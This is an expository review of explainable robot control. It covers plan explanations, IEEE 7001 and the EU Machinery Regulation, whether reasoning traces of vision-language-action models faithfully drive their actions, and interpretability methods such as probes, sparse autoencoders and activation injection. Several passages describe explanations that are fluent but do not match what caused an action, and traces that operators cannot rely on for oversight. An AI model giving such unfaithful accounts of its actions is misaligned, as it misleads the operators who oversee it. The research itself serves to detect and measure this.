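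The search robot's operator might see it set off for room 14 on a 35-metre route through the loading bay, although a 20-metre corridor also leads there. The robot's map may differ from the operator's in dozens of details, such as the widths of doors, but "rubble blocks the corridor" is enough to explain the choice. If the operator can see in the video that the rubble is only a fallen curtain, they know which entry on the map to correct. Chakraborti and colleagues allow the person to dispute the explanation and get the robot's model changed instead.

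The robot could also avoid the need for an explanation by taking the route the operator expects. This is somewhat less efficient, and it is impossible if rubble actually blocks the corridor.

The method depends on two strong assumptions, which Chakraborti and colleagues state. The robot has to know the person's model, in the same formal language as its own, and the person has to be as good at planning as the software. In practice, the robot would have to guess what its operator knows. If it wrongly assumed that the operator had heard about the rubble, it would leave out the fact they needed. An empirical follow-up with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), acknowledges that a person's abilities and preferences are hard to take into account even when the robot has a model of them.

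The 2024 book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* still defines an explanation as a change to the person's model that makes the robot's best plan the best one in that model too. This definition suits planners, which have a model to compare with the person's. A learned policy has no list of facts, such as whether an arm is tucked or a corridor is blocked, so an engineer would first have to build a separate model of the policy, and that model could be wrong.

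### Clear and wrong

The main objection to adding explanations is that they can be clear and still misstate what caused the robot's action, especially if separate software writes them after the controller has acted. Clearer wording makes this problem worse, because an operator who reads "turning left: sound detected" will probably stop looking for the cause, whereas one who reads "error 14" knows that they don't understand what happened.

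In *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications*, Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams (2022) argue that after-the-fact explanations of deep neural networks can be "deceptive", because nothing guarantees that the stated reason drove the behaviour. They argue that the robot's architecture has to tie what the robot says to what it computes, so the robot must be able to inspect its own goals, reasoning and decisions in enough detail to report them.

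DIARC is a robot architecture made of separate components. Other parts of the system monitor these components and can trace a fault to its cause. When someone gives the robot an instruction, the robot checks whether that person has the authority to give it, whether it can carry out the instruction, and whether it should. If any check fails, the robot refuses, and the failed check is its reason for refusing.

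For example, the search robot's operator might type "go down the stairs". If the robot's list of abilities includes a maximum slope and the stairs are steeper than that, it could reply, "I can't, because the stairs are too steep for me." The reply is faithful because the same check produced both the refusal and the reason. Scheutz and colleagues demonstrate such refusals in four dialogues with autonomous robots.

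They don't want the robot to report everything it computes, because a long account could leave the listener confused about which part matters. A shorter one may be more transparent. They also point out that people often hide their mistakes to avoid embarrassment, while a robot has no reputation to protect and can admit that it failed. But its manufacturer has a reputation and may prefer messages that don't blame the product.

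This reply answers the objection, but it gives up much of the appeal of a separate layer. An engineer can't add faithful explanations to just any controller, because the controller has to record its reasons in a form that other software can read. The layer was supposed to make such readable parts unnecessary. If DIARC used a trained network to recognise stairs, it could report that the network had detected stairs but not why. Some learned controllers now write out their reasoning before they act, which raises the same question of whether the text determines the movement.

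Engineers can make an added explanation layer safer by limiting what it presents as fact. Battery level, current target and sensor readings are facts the software can look up. A reason it has inferred from past behaviour should carry a warning, as in "Turned back. Cause not recorded, but 6 of the last 7 times the floor was shiny." This is less satisfying than a confident reason, but the operator knows they still have to check the floor.

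### IEEE 7001

Standards bodies and lawmakers have adopted the idea that robots should explain themselves. The engineering association IEEE developed a standard, IEEE 7001, for the transparency of autonomous systems of all kinds, from robot toys to loan software. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe a draft of the standard in *IEEE P7001*. Several of them, including Theodorou, Wortham and Dennis, also worked on readable controllers.

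The draft sets separate requirements for five groups, because each needs different information:

- users
- the general public and bystanders
- safety certification agencies
- accident investigators
- lawyers and expert witnesses

A bystander may need to know only that the machine is a robot and whether it is recording them. A certifier may need its source code, and an investigator needs a recording of what happened before an accident. Each group has a scale from 0, for no transparency, to 5. The draft's levels for the users of a robot are:

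| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | A manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances |
| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation of that information |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" |
| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if…?" |
| 5 | Not defined in the draft |

Level 3 would help operators explain the robot's behaviour, and level 4 would help them predict it. No level requires operators to be able to correct that behaviour. The levels for users are not cumulative, so a designer can provide one without the levels below it.

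Winfield and colleagues apply the draft to an imaginary hospital cleaning robot. They ask for a manual and an interactive guide but leave out levels 3 and 4, because the robot has only a few behaviours and can indicate them with lights and sounds. The case for levels 3 and 4 would be much stronger for a search robot that chooses its own route through a damaged building.

A robot can comply with the draft by reaching level 1 for just one of the five groups, which for many robots would mean supplying a good manual. Winfield and colleagues therefore say that merely claiming compliance would be misleading, and that manufacturers should report the level reached for each group. The right level depends on how much harm the robot could do.

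The draft defines transparency as the transfer of "honest" information relevant to the causes of a decision, so an invented reason would not qualify. But the test for each level is whether the required feature is present. An assessor could easily confirm that a search robot has a "why" button, but would need something like the replay test to find out whether the robot's answers are true. Winfield and colleagues report that the drafters disagreed about whether systems should interpret their own behaviour at all, since interpretation can introduce errors that a plain log would not contain. They also worried that explanations might make people overconfident.

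In 2021, levels 3 and 4 were described as beyond the state of the art in robotics. A language model can now answer either kind of question fluently about almost any robot, so the remaining difficulty is making sure the answer is true.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

IEEE 7001 is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will bind manufacturers who sell machines in the EU. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027, according to *Standards and Safety* (2026). FEES's *Ergonomics, Human Factors and Machinery* explains that some articles apply earlier, including those on penalties and on the bodies that assess machines.

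The requirement on explanation is in point 1.1.6(g) of Annex III, among the rules on ergonomics. According to the text reprinted by the compliance website Certifico, manufacturers must adapt certain machines to communicate their planned actions, "such as what it is going to do and why", in a way operators can understand. This applies "where relevant" to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate at varying levels of autonomy. The same point also covers responding to people appropriately, for instance through words, gestures or facial expressions.

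In Chen and colleagues' terms, "what it is going to do" is level 1 information and "why" is level 2. The wording leaves out level 3, so a manufacturer doesn't have to say how likely the action is to succeed.

The phrase "self-evolving" limits the rule's reach. R5 runs a fixed plan that a person wrote, so the rule would probably not apply to it, although R5 could easily comply. The rule would clearly cover a robot that keeps learning while it works, but it is less clear whether it covers a learned policy that stopped changing before the manufacturer sold it. The rule therefore applies mainly to the controllers whose decisions are hardest to explain.

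*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of an EU package to simplify its AI rules, took effect on 27 July 2026. Without it, a machine that used AI for a safety function would have faced requirements under both the Machinery Regulation and the EU's AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will now go directly into the Machinery Regulation. The aim was to avoid overlaps between the two laws, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. The duty to communicate planned actions never depended on the AI Act, because it was in the Machinery Regulation from the start.

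Point 1.1.6(g) requires explanations to be comprehensible but, unlike the IEEE draft, does not require them to be honest or relevant to the causes of the action. A manufacturer could arguably satisfy its wording with a tablet that shows "turning left: sound detected" just before each turn, even if the robot would have turned without the sound.

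## Learned controllers that write out their reasoning

Reasoning vision-language-action models (VLAs) are learned controllers that write a short text describing the scene and their plan before they move. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace or chain of thought. The model computes the movement from the camera image, the instruction and the trace, so the trace can affect the movement, unlike a message that separate software adds afterwards.

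### From image to text to movement

Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DeepThinkVLA*, describe a policy of this kind that controls a robot arm. They write it as two steps:

P(A, R | V, L) = P(R | V, L) × P(A | V, L, R)

The policy first produces a reasoning trace R from the image V and the instruction L, then a movement A from V, L and R.

*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) includes a reasoning trace that DeepThinkVLA wrote when told to turn on a stove. The trace gives the locations of the stove and its knob, notes that the arm is nearby, and ends with "Turn the knob on the stove." DeepThinkVLA then outputs ten small movements, each made of seven numbers: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. After these movements, it takes a new image and writes a new trace. A search robot built this way might write "Room 12 not searched. Floor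 ahead looks wet. Turn back", and its operator could read this before the robot moved.

The policy has to learn to write such text, but recordings of robots rarely include reasons. Yin and colleagues therefore had a large vision-language model write reasoning for the moments when the gripper opened or closed, and trained a smaller model to fill in the rest. These two models wrote the reasoning after the movements had taken place, and DeepThinkVLA learned to imitate it. It then trained in simulation, where it received a reward for completing the task and a small one for keeping to the text format, but none for giving a true explanation.

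Writing out reasoning also takes time. In *Fast ECoT*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sped up an earlier policy, embodied chain-of-thought (ECoT), which restates the task, makes a plan, picks a subtask and a move, and lists the visible objects before it acts. The original policy took about five seconds per action in their simulations. Only 8.4% of the plan changed from one step to the next, so they reused old text and updated it in the background. Their fastest version took about 0.7 seconds per action, but its text could describe the scene as it was a moment earlier.

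### Text that an operator can edit

Developers of these policies say a person can read and correct the trace. If the search robot's operator knows that the floor is only polished, they could change "looks wet" to "is dry" and let the robot continue. They wouldn't need to understand the network or wait for an engineer to retrain it.

There is some evidence that editing a policy's reasoning trace can correct its behavior. Trinh and colleagues report that, in the original ECoT study, using human feedback to rewrite the trace once per run raised success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%. The instruction was already correct in that test, so the rewritten trace fixed the policy's own mistakes.

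Editing the trace helps only if the robot's movement depends on the part the operator changes. If the search robot turns back because of the door frame, it will still turn back after the operator edits the trace.

### Useful text and faithful text

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola et al., 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the policy produced the action. Suppose a self-driving car changes lanes and its written reasoning cites a fallen tree. If that reasoning is faithful, the car should stay in its lane when someone removes the tree from the image.

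A reasoning trace can be useful without faithfully describing how the policy chooses its actions, partly because learning to write the trace can improve the policy in ways that don't depend on the text. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) concludes that reasoning helps when it shapes the network's internal representations during training, and that making the text longer or more explicit is not enough.

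The DeepThinkVLA results fit this view. When Yin and colleagues changed how the simulated robot's actions played out, the success rate fell by 32.0 percentage points for a policy that had only imitated written reasoning and by 31.6 for a policy with no reasoning, so the text had not helped. After the reasoning policy practiced with rewards, its loss shrank to 24.4 points. Blocking the text raised the loss only to 27.7, so less than half of the improvement depended on having the text during the test.

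Foutter and colleagues looked for a similar gap in Alpamayo, a family of driving models from NVIDIA. An annotator compared the traces a model wrote for 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning. The training often improved the car's path even when the trace stayed the same or got worse. This suggests that the trace and the path are loosely connected, but it doesn't show what caused any particular path.

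They then trained a critic, Pinocchio, to check five links in each trace: whether the description fits the image, the justification fits the description, the chosen manoeuvre fits the justification, and the path fits both the manoeuvre and the justification. They used its verdicts as a reward for a driving policy of their own. On about 20,000 German driving scenes, the results were:

| What the extra training rewarded | Average path error (lower is better) | Traces that passed all five checks |
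|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 6.12 | 27.7% |
| An accurate path | 4.17 | 43.4% |
| Agreement with expert reasoning | 4.28 | 57.5% |
| An accurate path and Pinocchio's approval | 4.32 | 61.4% |

Pinocchio made the traces more consistent but slightly reduced accuracy, and almost four in ten traces still failed at least one check. Google's Gemini model supplied both the labels that trained Pinocchio and the final scores, so some of the gain may reflect Gemini's biases. However, Gemini's judgements matched those of the majority of four human annotators on 87% to 95% of the links they checked.

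In a harder test, Foutter and colleagues used an image generator to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. The Pinocchio-trained policy produced a suitable path in 31.8% of them. It both responded suitably and gave the hazard as its reason in only 7.6%, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. That is five scenes against three, which Foutter and colleagues describe as a 1.6-fold improvement. More strikingly, the policy's text did not properly account for its reaction in about 16 of the 21 scenes where it reacted well.

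Even a trace that passes every check may be unfaithful, as Foutter and colleagues acknowledge, because the policy can compute its movement without using the text. The search robot might write "floor looks wet, turn back" and turn back every time, even though the door frame actually makes it turn. To detect this, a researcher has to change something and see how the movement responds.

### Cutting the reasoning short

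Duan and colleagues do this by interrupting the trace. They stop it after i steps, make the policy act immediately, and compare the resulting action, Aᵢ, with the action A that follows the complete trace. They call the difference action faithfulness:

AFᵢ = ‖Aᵢ − A‖₁

The bars with the small 1 mean the sum of the differences between corresponding numbers, ignoring minus signs. Suppose the search robot's full trace leads to a speed of 0.2 and a turn of 0.6. With no trace, it would have chosen 0.5 and 0.1, which gives a score of 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. After writing only its plan, it would have chosen 0.3 and 0.5, which gives 0.2. Most of the change therefore came with the plan rather than the text after it.

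Duan and colleagues take a high score to mean that the action depends on text the robot has yet to write. Fast ECoT scored about as well as the original ECoT at most steps, though the version that updates its text in the background generally scored lower. The score was notably low when they allowed no reasoning, so the robot would often have moved in much the same way without writing anything. They think this is because they built on OpenVLA, a policy that had learned to act without writing text.

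The measure shows whether the text affects the robot's actions, but not whether the robot does what the text describes. A policy that normally acts after a complete trace may also behave oddly after half of one because half a trace is unfamiliar. This would raise the score without making the explanation more truthful.

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) changes the meaning of a driving model's written reasoning while keeping the scene the same, then checks whether the car's path changes to match. It also removes an important object from the image and checks whether the text and the path change together. If the text stops mentioning a pedestrian but the car still brakes, something else probably caused the braking. *VLADriveBench* (2026) also tests whether the reasoning affects the driving, but does so while the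 car drives in simulation, where each movement affects what the camera shows next.

### Two results on the same policy

Two 2026 papers tested whether correcting DeepThinkVLA's text changes what the arm does, and at first sight they disagree.

Trinh and colleagues used ten simulated tasks that all take place in one scene. The image fits every task, so only language determines the goal. With the right instruction, the policy succeeded in 97.3% of runs. When the instruction named the wrong object, the policy wrote a reasoning trace to match and succeeded in only 11.5%. The researchers then kept the wrong instruction but supplied the trace that the policy writes for the right one. The success rate rose to 59.3%, with gains on all ten tasks.

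The researchers predicted before the experiment that the right trace would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of normal. Success was still 38.0 points below normal, so the trace did not simply override the instruction. Part of the shortfall may come from the conflict between the trace and the instruction, or from the way the researchers inserted the trace.

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, kept the instruction unchanged and corrected the policy's written mistakes about the scene. In one case, the policy wrote that the gripper was holding a box of cream cheese when the gripper was empty. Correcting this barely changed the movement. In a sample of 996 reasoning traces, their method raised the share of correct statements about the grasp from 69.3% to 90.2%. Yet when they used it in 1,509 simulated runs, task success went from 78.86% to 78.26%. In a separate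 test of 100 runs, the policy succeeded 86 times with its own text, 89 times with correct text and 91 times with no text. Those differences could be due to chance, and the test was too small to rule out an effect of about ten points.

Karnik and colleagues also compared what the policy wrote about grasping or releasing with what the gripper's fingers did next. The fingers moved as stated 9.0% of the time, moved the opposite way 14.9% of the time, and otherwise moved by no more than 2 millimetres. Some of these small movements may be harmless, since the arm may need several rounds of movement to reach an object before it closes the gripper. That delay is less likely to explain the opposite movements.

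| | Trinh and colleagues | Karnik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Named the wrong object | Correct |
| What the corrected text supplied | The goal, which no other input contained | Mainly the state of the grasp and the next action, which the policy could often work out from the images |
| Tasks | Ten in which only language fixes the goal | Four sets, most of which leave less for language to decide |
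| Success before and after | 11.5% → 59.3% | 78.86% → 78.26% |

The results probably don't conflict. Both would make sense if the policy used the text to identify its goal but relied on its cameras to tell whether it was holding something. Karnik and colleagues' method also did not improve statements about which object was which, 94.4% of which were already correct, so it hardly affected the kind of statement that mattered most in the other experiment.

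Neither paper tested this explanation directly. A researcher could do so by giving the policy a wrong instruction and correcting the goal in some runs, the grasp in others, and both in the rest. If the explanation is right, correcting the goal should help much more than correcting the grasp.

The repair result is also of limited use to an operator, who can usually retype a wrong instruction after noticing it. Operators need to edit the trace when the instruction is right but the robot has misread the scene, as when the search robot takes a polished floor for a wet one. Editing worked in that situation for ECoT but made little difference for DeepThinkVLA. Editable text therefore doesn't guarantee control over the robot, and engineers need to test which kinds of edit work on each policy before they offer the feature to operators.

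### Acting first and explaining afterwards

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a policy that relied heavily on its written reasoning in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*. When they gave it an incorrect reasoning trace, its score for choosing a driving direction fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. Such a policy gives an operator real influence, but an error in the trace can also spoil a decision that the policy would have got right from the image alone.

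Lin and colleagues trained policies to choose an action first and write the explanation afterwards. In both driving and robot manipulation, these policies did better than ones that reasoned first and ones that wrote nothing. Reasoning first helped weaker models but could make stronger ones worse. The researchers point out that the action-first and reasoning-first policies also differed in their training, so the order may not fully explain the difference in performance.

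If the pattern holds, engineers will have a good reason to put the explanation after the action as models improve. The operator would see the same sort of text on the tablet, but it would be written after the decision, like the reasons a shopper gives after choosing a stocking, so editing it would not change that action.

### Checking the action against the plan

One remedy is to check each movement before the robot carries it out. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, found that a reasoning VLA could write a correct plan to pick up the soup and then reach for the cream cheese. Their method, SEAL, works in three steps:

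1. The policy writes a plan and proposes several possible movements, usually ten.
2. A simulator predicts how each one would end.
3. A vision-language model compares the predicted final image with the plan, and the robot carries out the first movement that passes.

SEAL succeeded in 94% to 97% of runs on familiar tasks. On new combinations of familiar skills, it beat earlier methods by up to 15%. When the viewpoint and background changed, its success rate fell to 45%, which was still better than the alternatives.

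SEAL mainly helps an operator predict what the robot will do. If the tablet shows "enter room 12", the robot is more likely to do so with SEAL. The plan also helps determine the movement, since a different plan would let different movements pass. But SEAL doesn't reveal why the policy wrote that plan, and it helps the robot carry out a bad plan as reliably as a good one.

The check also needs an accurate prediction of what each movement will do. Wu and colleagues made these predictions with copies of the simulator in which they tested the robot, so they were unusually accurate. A real search robot would need a learned model or a digital copy of the building, and neither would be reliable among shifting rubble. The vision-language model can also make mistakes, particularly when something blocks the view. SEAL chooses only from the proposed movements, so it has no good option if none of them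 would work.

### Steering the text while the robot writes it

Karnik and colleagues correct the trace itself. Their method, TRUST, uses a second model that reads the unfinished trace, looks at the same images as the policy, and estimates whether the finished text will be correct. When the estimate falls below a threshold, TRUST changes the odds of the next word:

new P(w) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × (g(w) − ḡ))

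P(w) is the policy's own probability for w, which is a word or part of a word. The score g(w) is higher if w is likely to lead to a correct trace, and ḡ is the average score of the ten most likely candidates. β sets how strongly TRUST intervenes.

Suppose the search robot has written "the door is", and there are only two candidates: "closed" at 0.7 and "open" at 0.3. The door is in fact open, and the second model scores the words −0.1 and 0.1. With β = 10, the probability of "open" becomes:

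0.3e / (0.3e + 0.7e⁻¹) ≈ 0.76

On Alpamayo 1.5, TRUST raised the share of correct traces from 75.9% to 90.0%, as scored by an AI judge. With a different AI judge and a smaller sample, the share rose from 67.8% to 79.5%. TRUST also turned 5.6% of the correct traces into incorrect ones.

Unlike DeepThinkVLA, Alpamayo then drove better. In 300 difficult simulated drives, the collision rate fell from 15.33% to 10.67%. In one scene, the car was turning left and its arrow was yellow, but the model had planned to continue because the light for traffic going straight was green. With the corrected text, the car slowed to a stop.

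*CausalDriveBench* (2026) found the opposite in another scene, where Alpamayo 1.5 planned the same path even when researchers replaced its reasoning trace with texts that called for incompatible actions. The trace therefore sometimes has no effect on the path, though one scene can't show how often. An operator who sees the model respond to a correction at one junction can't assume that it will respond at the next.

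TRUST also adds about 81% to Alpamayo's computing time. Each decision took about 2.3 seconds on a data-centre chip, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 32 metres in that time. The delay would matter less for a slow search robot.

TRUST could lead operators to rely too much on the text written by a policy such as DeepThinkVLA. It makes the text more accurate without making the arm follow it much more closely, so an operator who checks the text against the video will find fewer mistakes and may trust it more.

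### Reasoning in numbers

Some researchers are giving up on text because they think language is poorly suited to controlling movement. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, point out that a step such as "pick up the bowl" covers many movements and contains little information about the one needed now. Words are also a clumsy way to specify a gripper's exact angle.

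One policy reasons in "continuous thoughts", which are lists of numbers that it never turns into text. In the main setup, it produces at most two lists, each compressed to 128 numbers, before it plans a movement. During training, a second copy of the model has to predict the right action from the same numbers, which discourages the first copy from developing a code that only it can use. On two real robots, the method raised average success on subtasks by 40.4% and 26.3% over the vision-language-action model it was built on.

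The numbers contain information about the task. When someone threw a pair of green socks from the robot's left to its right, a plot of the numbers moved from the pattern for socks on the left towards the pattern for socks on the right. Researchers could see this because they had recorded both patterns beforehand and knew where the socks were. An operator during a search would have only the numbers, with no sentence to read or correct.

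## Looking inside a learned controller

A robot's written explanation of how its controller chose an action can be wrong, even when the controller writes it before the robot moves. The numbers inside the controller's trained network are more reliable evidence, because the network computes the movement from them. Researchers can record these numbers, change some of them and run the network again, an approach called mechanistic interpretability.

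Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) point out in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* that engineers can inspect a traditional robot's control model but can only watch when a VLA fails. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) give the example of a gripper that closes short of a bowl in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*. The policy may have misjudged the bowl's position or started closing too early, and the two mistakes look identical from the outside. An engineer could avoid this problem by training a network small enough to interpret, but many current VLAs have billions of parameters.

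### Activations and probes

A VLA splits its input into pieces, such as patches of the camera image and words of the instruction, and turns each piece into a list of numbers. Each layer of the network turns these lists into new ones, called activations. In π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, the part that produces movements has 18 layers. Each layer outputs 1,024 numbers for each of 50 upcoming actions, so a single pass produces more than 900,000 numbers.

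Suppose that one layer of the search robot's policy outputs only two numbers, and that they are 1.2 and 1.6 when a person is in view. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. Researchers find the weights by fitting them to recordings for which they already know the answer. With weights of 0.6 and 0.8, the probe gives:

0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2.0

If empty rooms usually score below 1, a score of 2 suggests that someone is there.

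Probes can recover a lot of information. Buurmeijer and colleagues (*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2026) used them to work out the position of a robot's hand. The probes accounted for 81% to 100% of the variation in position but were worse at predicting the robot's actions. Lu, Li and colleagues (*Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, 2025) identified the states of objects and actions inside the OpenVLA policy with over 90% accuracy. They passed the results to DIARC, the architecture that lets robots give a true reason for refusing an instruction, so that DIARC could monitor the policy in real time.

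However, a probe can show that the network contains some information, but not that the policy uses it. Grant and colleagues found that probes could identify the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy in every language-using model they tested. Yet when they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 runs. A search robot that behaved like this could drive through a door while its tablet correctly displayed "instruction: do not enter".

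### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what a researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that finds recurring patterns, called features, in the policy's activations without needing labels. Features are useful because a single activation rarely has one clear meaning. A policy has to represent more things than a layer has activations, so it spreads each thing across several of them.

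In the two-number layer, suppose that a door adds (1, 0), a shiny floor adds (0, 1) and a person adds (0.6, 0.8), each multiplied by a strength. The activation (1.2, 1.6) could then come from a person at strength 2.0, or from a door at 1.2 together with a shiny floor at 1.6. The autoencoder chooses by minimising:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths)

Here x is the activation, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction, and λ sets how heavily large totals are penalized. Both answers reconstruct the activation exactly, so the first term is zero. The strengths add up to 2.0 for the person and 2.8 for the door and floor, so the autoencoder selects the person. This choice assumes that only a few features are active at once. If the robot were facing a door and a shiny floor at those strengths, the autoencoder would wrongly identify a person.

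Someone still has to name the features, usually a researcher who looks at the moments when a feature is most active and writes down what they have in common. According to Ahmed and colleagues, an earlier study of π0.5 and OpenVLA found that at most one feature in ten was general, while most responded only to a narrow set of scenes or runs. A name based on one building might therefore be wrong in another. Ahmed and colleagues instead chose names by a fixed rule and counted a name only if it was correct at least 90% of the time the feature was active in new runs. Many names passed this test, including some for a task the autoencoder had not been trained on.

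To find out whether a policy uses a feature, researchers can hold the feature at a high value while the robot runs. In OpenVLA, this drove the arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 movement features. In π0.5, holding a feature named for movement in one direction had the opposite effect, cutting the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. The name correctly described when the feature was active, but an operator who relied on it to steer the arm would have sent the arm the wrong way.

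### Replaying one task during another

Grant and colleagues wanted to know whether VLAs find the object named in the instruction or just move to where that object stood during training. Individual features can't settle this, because the object and its usual position occur together in the training data. The researchers therefore replaced whole sets of activations, a method called activation injection:

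1. Record the activations while the policy completes task A.
2. Start task B, with B's instruction and B's scene in front of the camera.
3. At every step, overwrite the activations in certain layers with those from task A.
4. Compare the resulting movements with the policy's normal movements for A and B.

For the search robot, this would mean recording the values (1.2, 1.6) in a room with a person and copying them into a run through an empty room. If the robot then slowed down as it does near people, those values must affect its speed.

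The whole project covered over 420,000 rollouts, nearly all in simulation, on five VLAs and ACT, a small control policy that takes no instructions. With injected activations, π0.5 repeated task A's path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes and completed task B in 2.6%. Random activation changes of the same size had no consistent effect on which task its movements resembled.

The other models gave less clear results, partly because the researchers' main measure leaves out steps where the movement resembled both tasks about equally.

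| Model | Followed task A, near-ties left out | Followed task A, near-ties counted |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 52.8%* |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7%* |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% |

*Based on the velocity of the robot's hand instead of the policy's output.

The two lowest figures in the middle column are averages of widely differing results. SmolVLA followed task A in 78.6% of episodes when the researchers injected activations into the part that produces movements, but in only 25.6% when they injected them into the part that processes images and language. They also overwrote less of each layer in SmolVLA than in the other models, which may have weakened the effect. GR00T N1.5's figure ranged from 85.6% on one set of tasks to 33.3% on another. The injection didn't change ACT's output at all, so ACT was not a useful control.

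An engineer therefore can't assume that a finding about one VLA applies to another. The models also depend on language to very different degrees. With no instruction, OpenVLA-OFT completed 96.0% of one set of tasks, π0.5 completed 31.6%, and SmolVLA completed none.

### Stored positions or an understood task

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a real robot arm. When they injected activations from stacking blocks while telling the arm to put a soft toy in a bowl, it stacked the blocks in 26 of 26 runs. When they injected activations from the toy task while telling it to stack blocks, it moved the toy in 18 of 26 runs, and in the rest it reached for the toy but failed to grasp it. Without injection, it never did the wrong task.

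They then moved the object from task A by 10 to 15 cm and injected the old activations. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the object's old position, closed its gripper on air or on the wrong block, and let go. Grant and colleagues conclude that the activations contain a movement tied to fixed positions. If they had contained an idea such as "pick up the toy", the arm should have gone wherever the toy was.

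This is weaker evidence about the policy as a whole than it appears. The researchers overwrote the last two of the 18 layers that produce movements, after the policy had already used the camera image to determine where to go. They report that replaying these layers with the same starting noise reproduces the recorded action exactly. The arm was in effect playing back a recording, so it would have gone to the old position however well the policy represented the task. Without injection, the same policy reached for the moved object.

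Other results better support the idea of stored positions. In simulation, moving the objects reduced π0.5's success rate from 92–98% to 8–38%. Changing the object's name in the instruction did not significantly change where the hand ended up. On one task, π0.5 failed from 25 consecutive starting layouts but succeeded from 23 of the 25 layouts on one side of them and 20 of the 25 on the other. A policy that relied on familiar positions would behave this way, but so might one whose vision had become less reliable during fine-tuning, which other researchers have proposed as an explanation for similar failures.

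There is also some evidence that VLAs represent the task itself. Grant and colleagues replaced π0.5's instruction with meaningless filler, then added a single pattern to an early layer of the part that processes images and language. The policy completed the intended task in 113 of 150 runs, compared with 12 without the edit and 6 with a random pattern. Similar edits worked on four of the five VLAs. These models seem to represent the goal at least partly separately from the movement. A search robot could therefore represent "look behind the cabinet" correctly and still drive to where cabinets usually stood in its training recordings.

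### Changing speed, height and target

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025), researchers changed a robot's speed and height by editing neurons, usually in groups of 10 or 20. Each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers to its layer's output, multiplied by the neuron's activity. Because the policy was built from a language model, the researchers could find the words each list made most likely by comparing it with the model's vocabulary. They picked neurons associated with words such as "fast" or "slow" and held their activity at a set value while the robot ran.

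In simulation, OpenVLA's hand moved 27.73% further on average when the "fast" neurons were edited than when the "slow" ones were. On a real arm running a different policy, π0-FAST, editing the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths and editing the "slow" neurons produced the slowest predicted movements. Editing the "high" and "fast" neurons made little difference. Adding words such as "low" to the instruction had less effect than editing the neurons. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unedited movements, and Häon and colleagues compared the movements the policy predicted with each edit.

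If an operator wants the search robot to move more slowly near rubble, an ordinary speed limit in the motor software would be safer than a control that adjusts neurons in the learned controller. Häon and colleagues warn that one group of neurons can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a neuron's meaning can change between tasks and models.

Later methods can also change which object a robot picks up. In *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), researchers told a policy to pick up one object, such as an apple, and edited two or three features so that it would pick up another, such as a banana. The robot put the second object in the basket in 93.3% of 60 runs, compared with 75.0% when they edited features from an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The new method lets one feature vary in several dimensions, which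 suits quantities such as position. An operator could more easily retype the instruction, so the result is mainly useful as evidence that the features affect the robot's choice.

### How two models respond to altered instructions

An operator also needs to know which words in an instruction affect the robot. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, tested this on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 using 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations. They altered the instructions in five ways:

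- replacing a word with a synonym
- replacing a word with a more general one, such as "fruit" for "apple"
- reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right"
- naming an object that was not in the scene
- deleting the whole instruction

To find where each change mattered, the researchers ran the model with the altered instruction, restored one layer's activations from the original run, and measured the effect on the predicted movement. This is slow because every layer needs its own run, so they used a faster approximation for most of the work and checked it on selected layers.

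Both models reacted strongly to reversed directions and missing instructions, but only weakly to rewording and to mentions of objects that weren't there. If the search robot ran on such a model and its operator typed "look behind the piano" in a room without one, it might move much as if they had typed "cabinet". The operator could easily conclude that the robot had found a piano.

In GR00T N1.7, the instruction had most of its effect in the early layers. The pattern in π0.5 is less certain because the approximation's correlation with the full method was 0.089, compared with 0.946 for GR00T N1.7. Wulff and Cangelosi compared every prediction with the original demonstration, so they could show that a word affected the movement but not that the model had understood it. They didn't test any of the altered instructions on the robot.

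### When a good reconstruction ruins the behaviour

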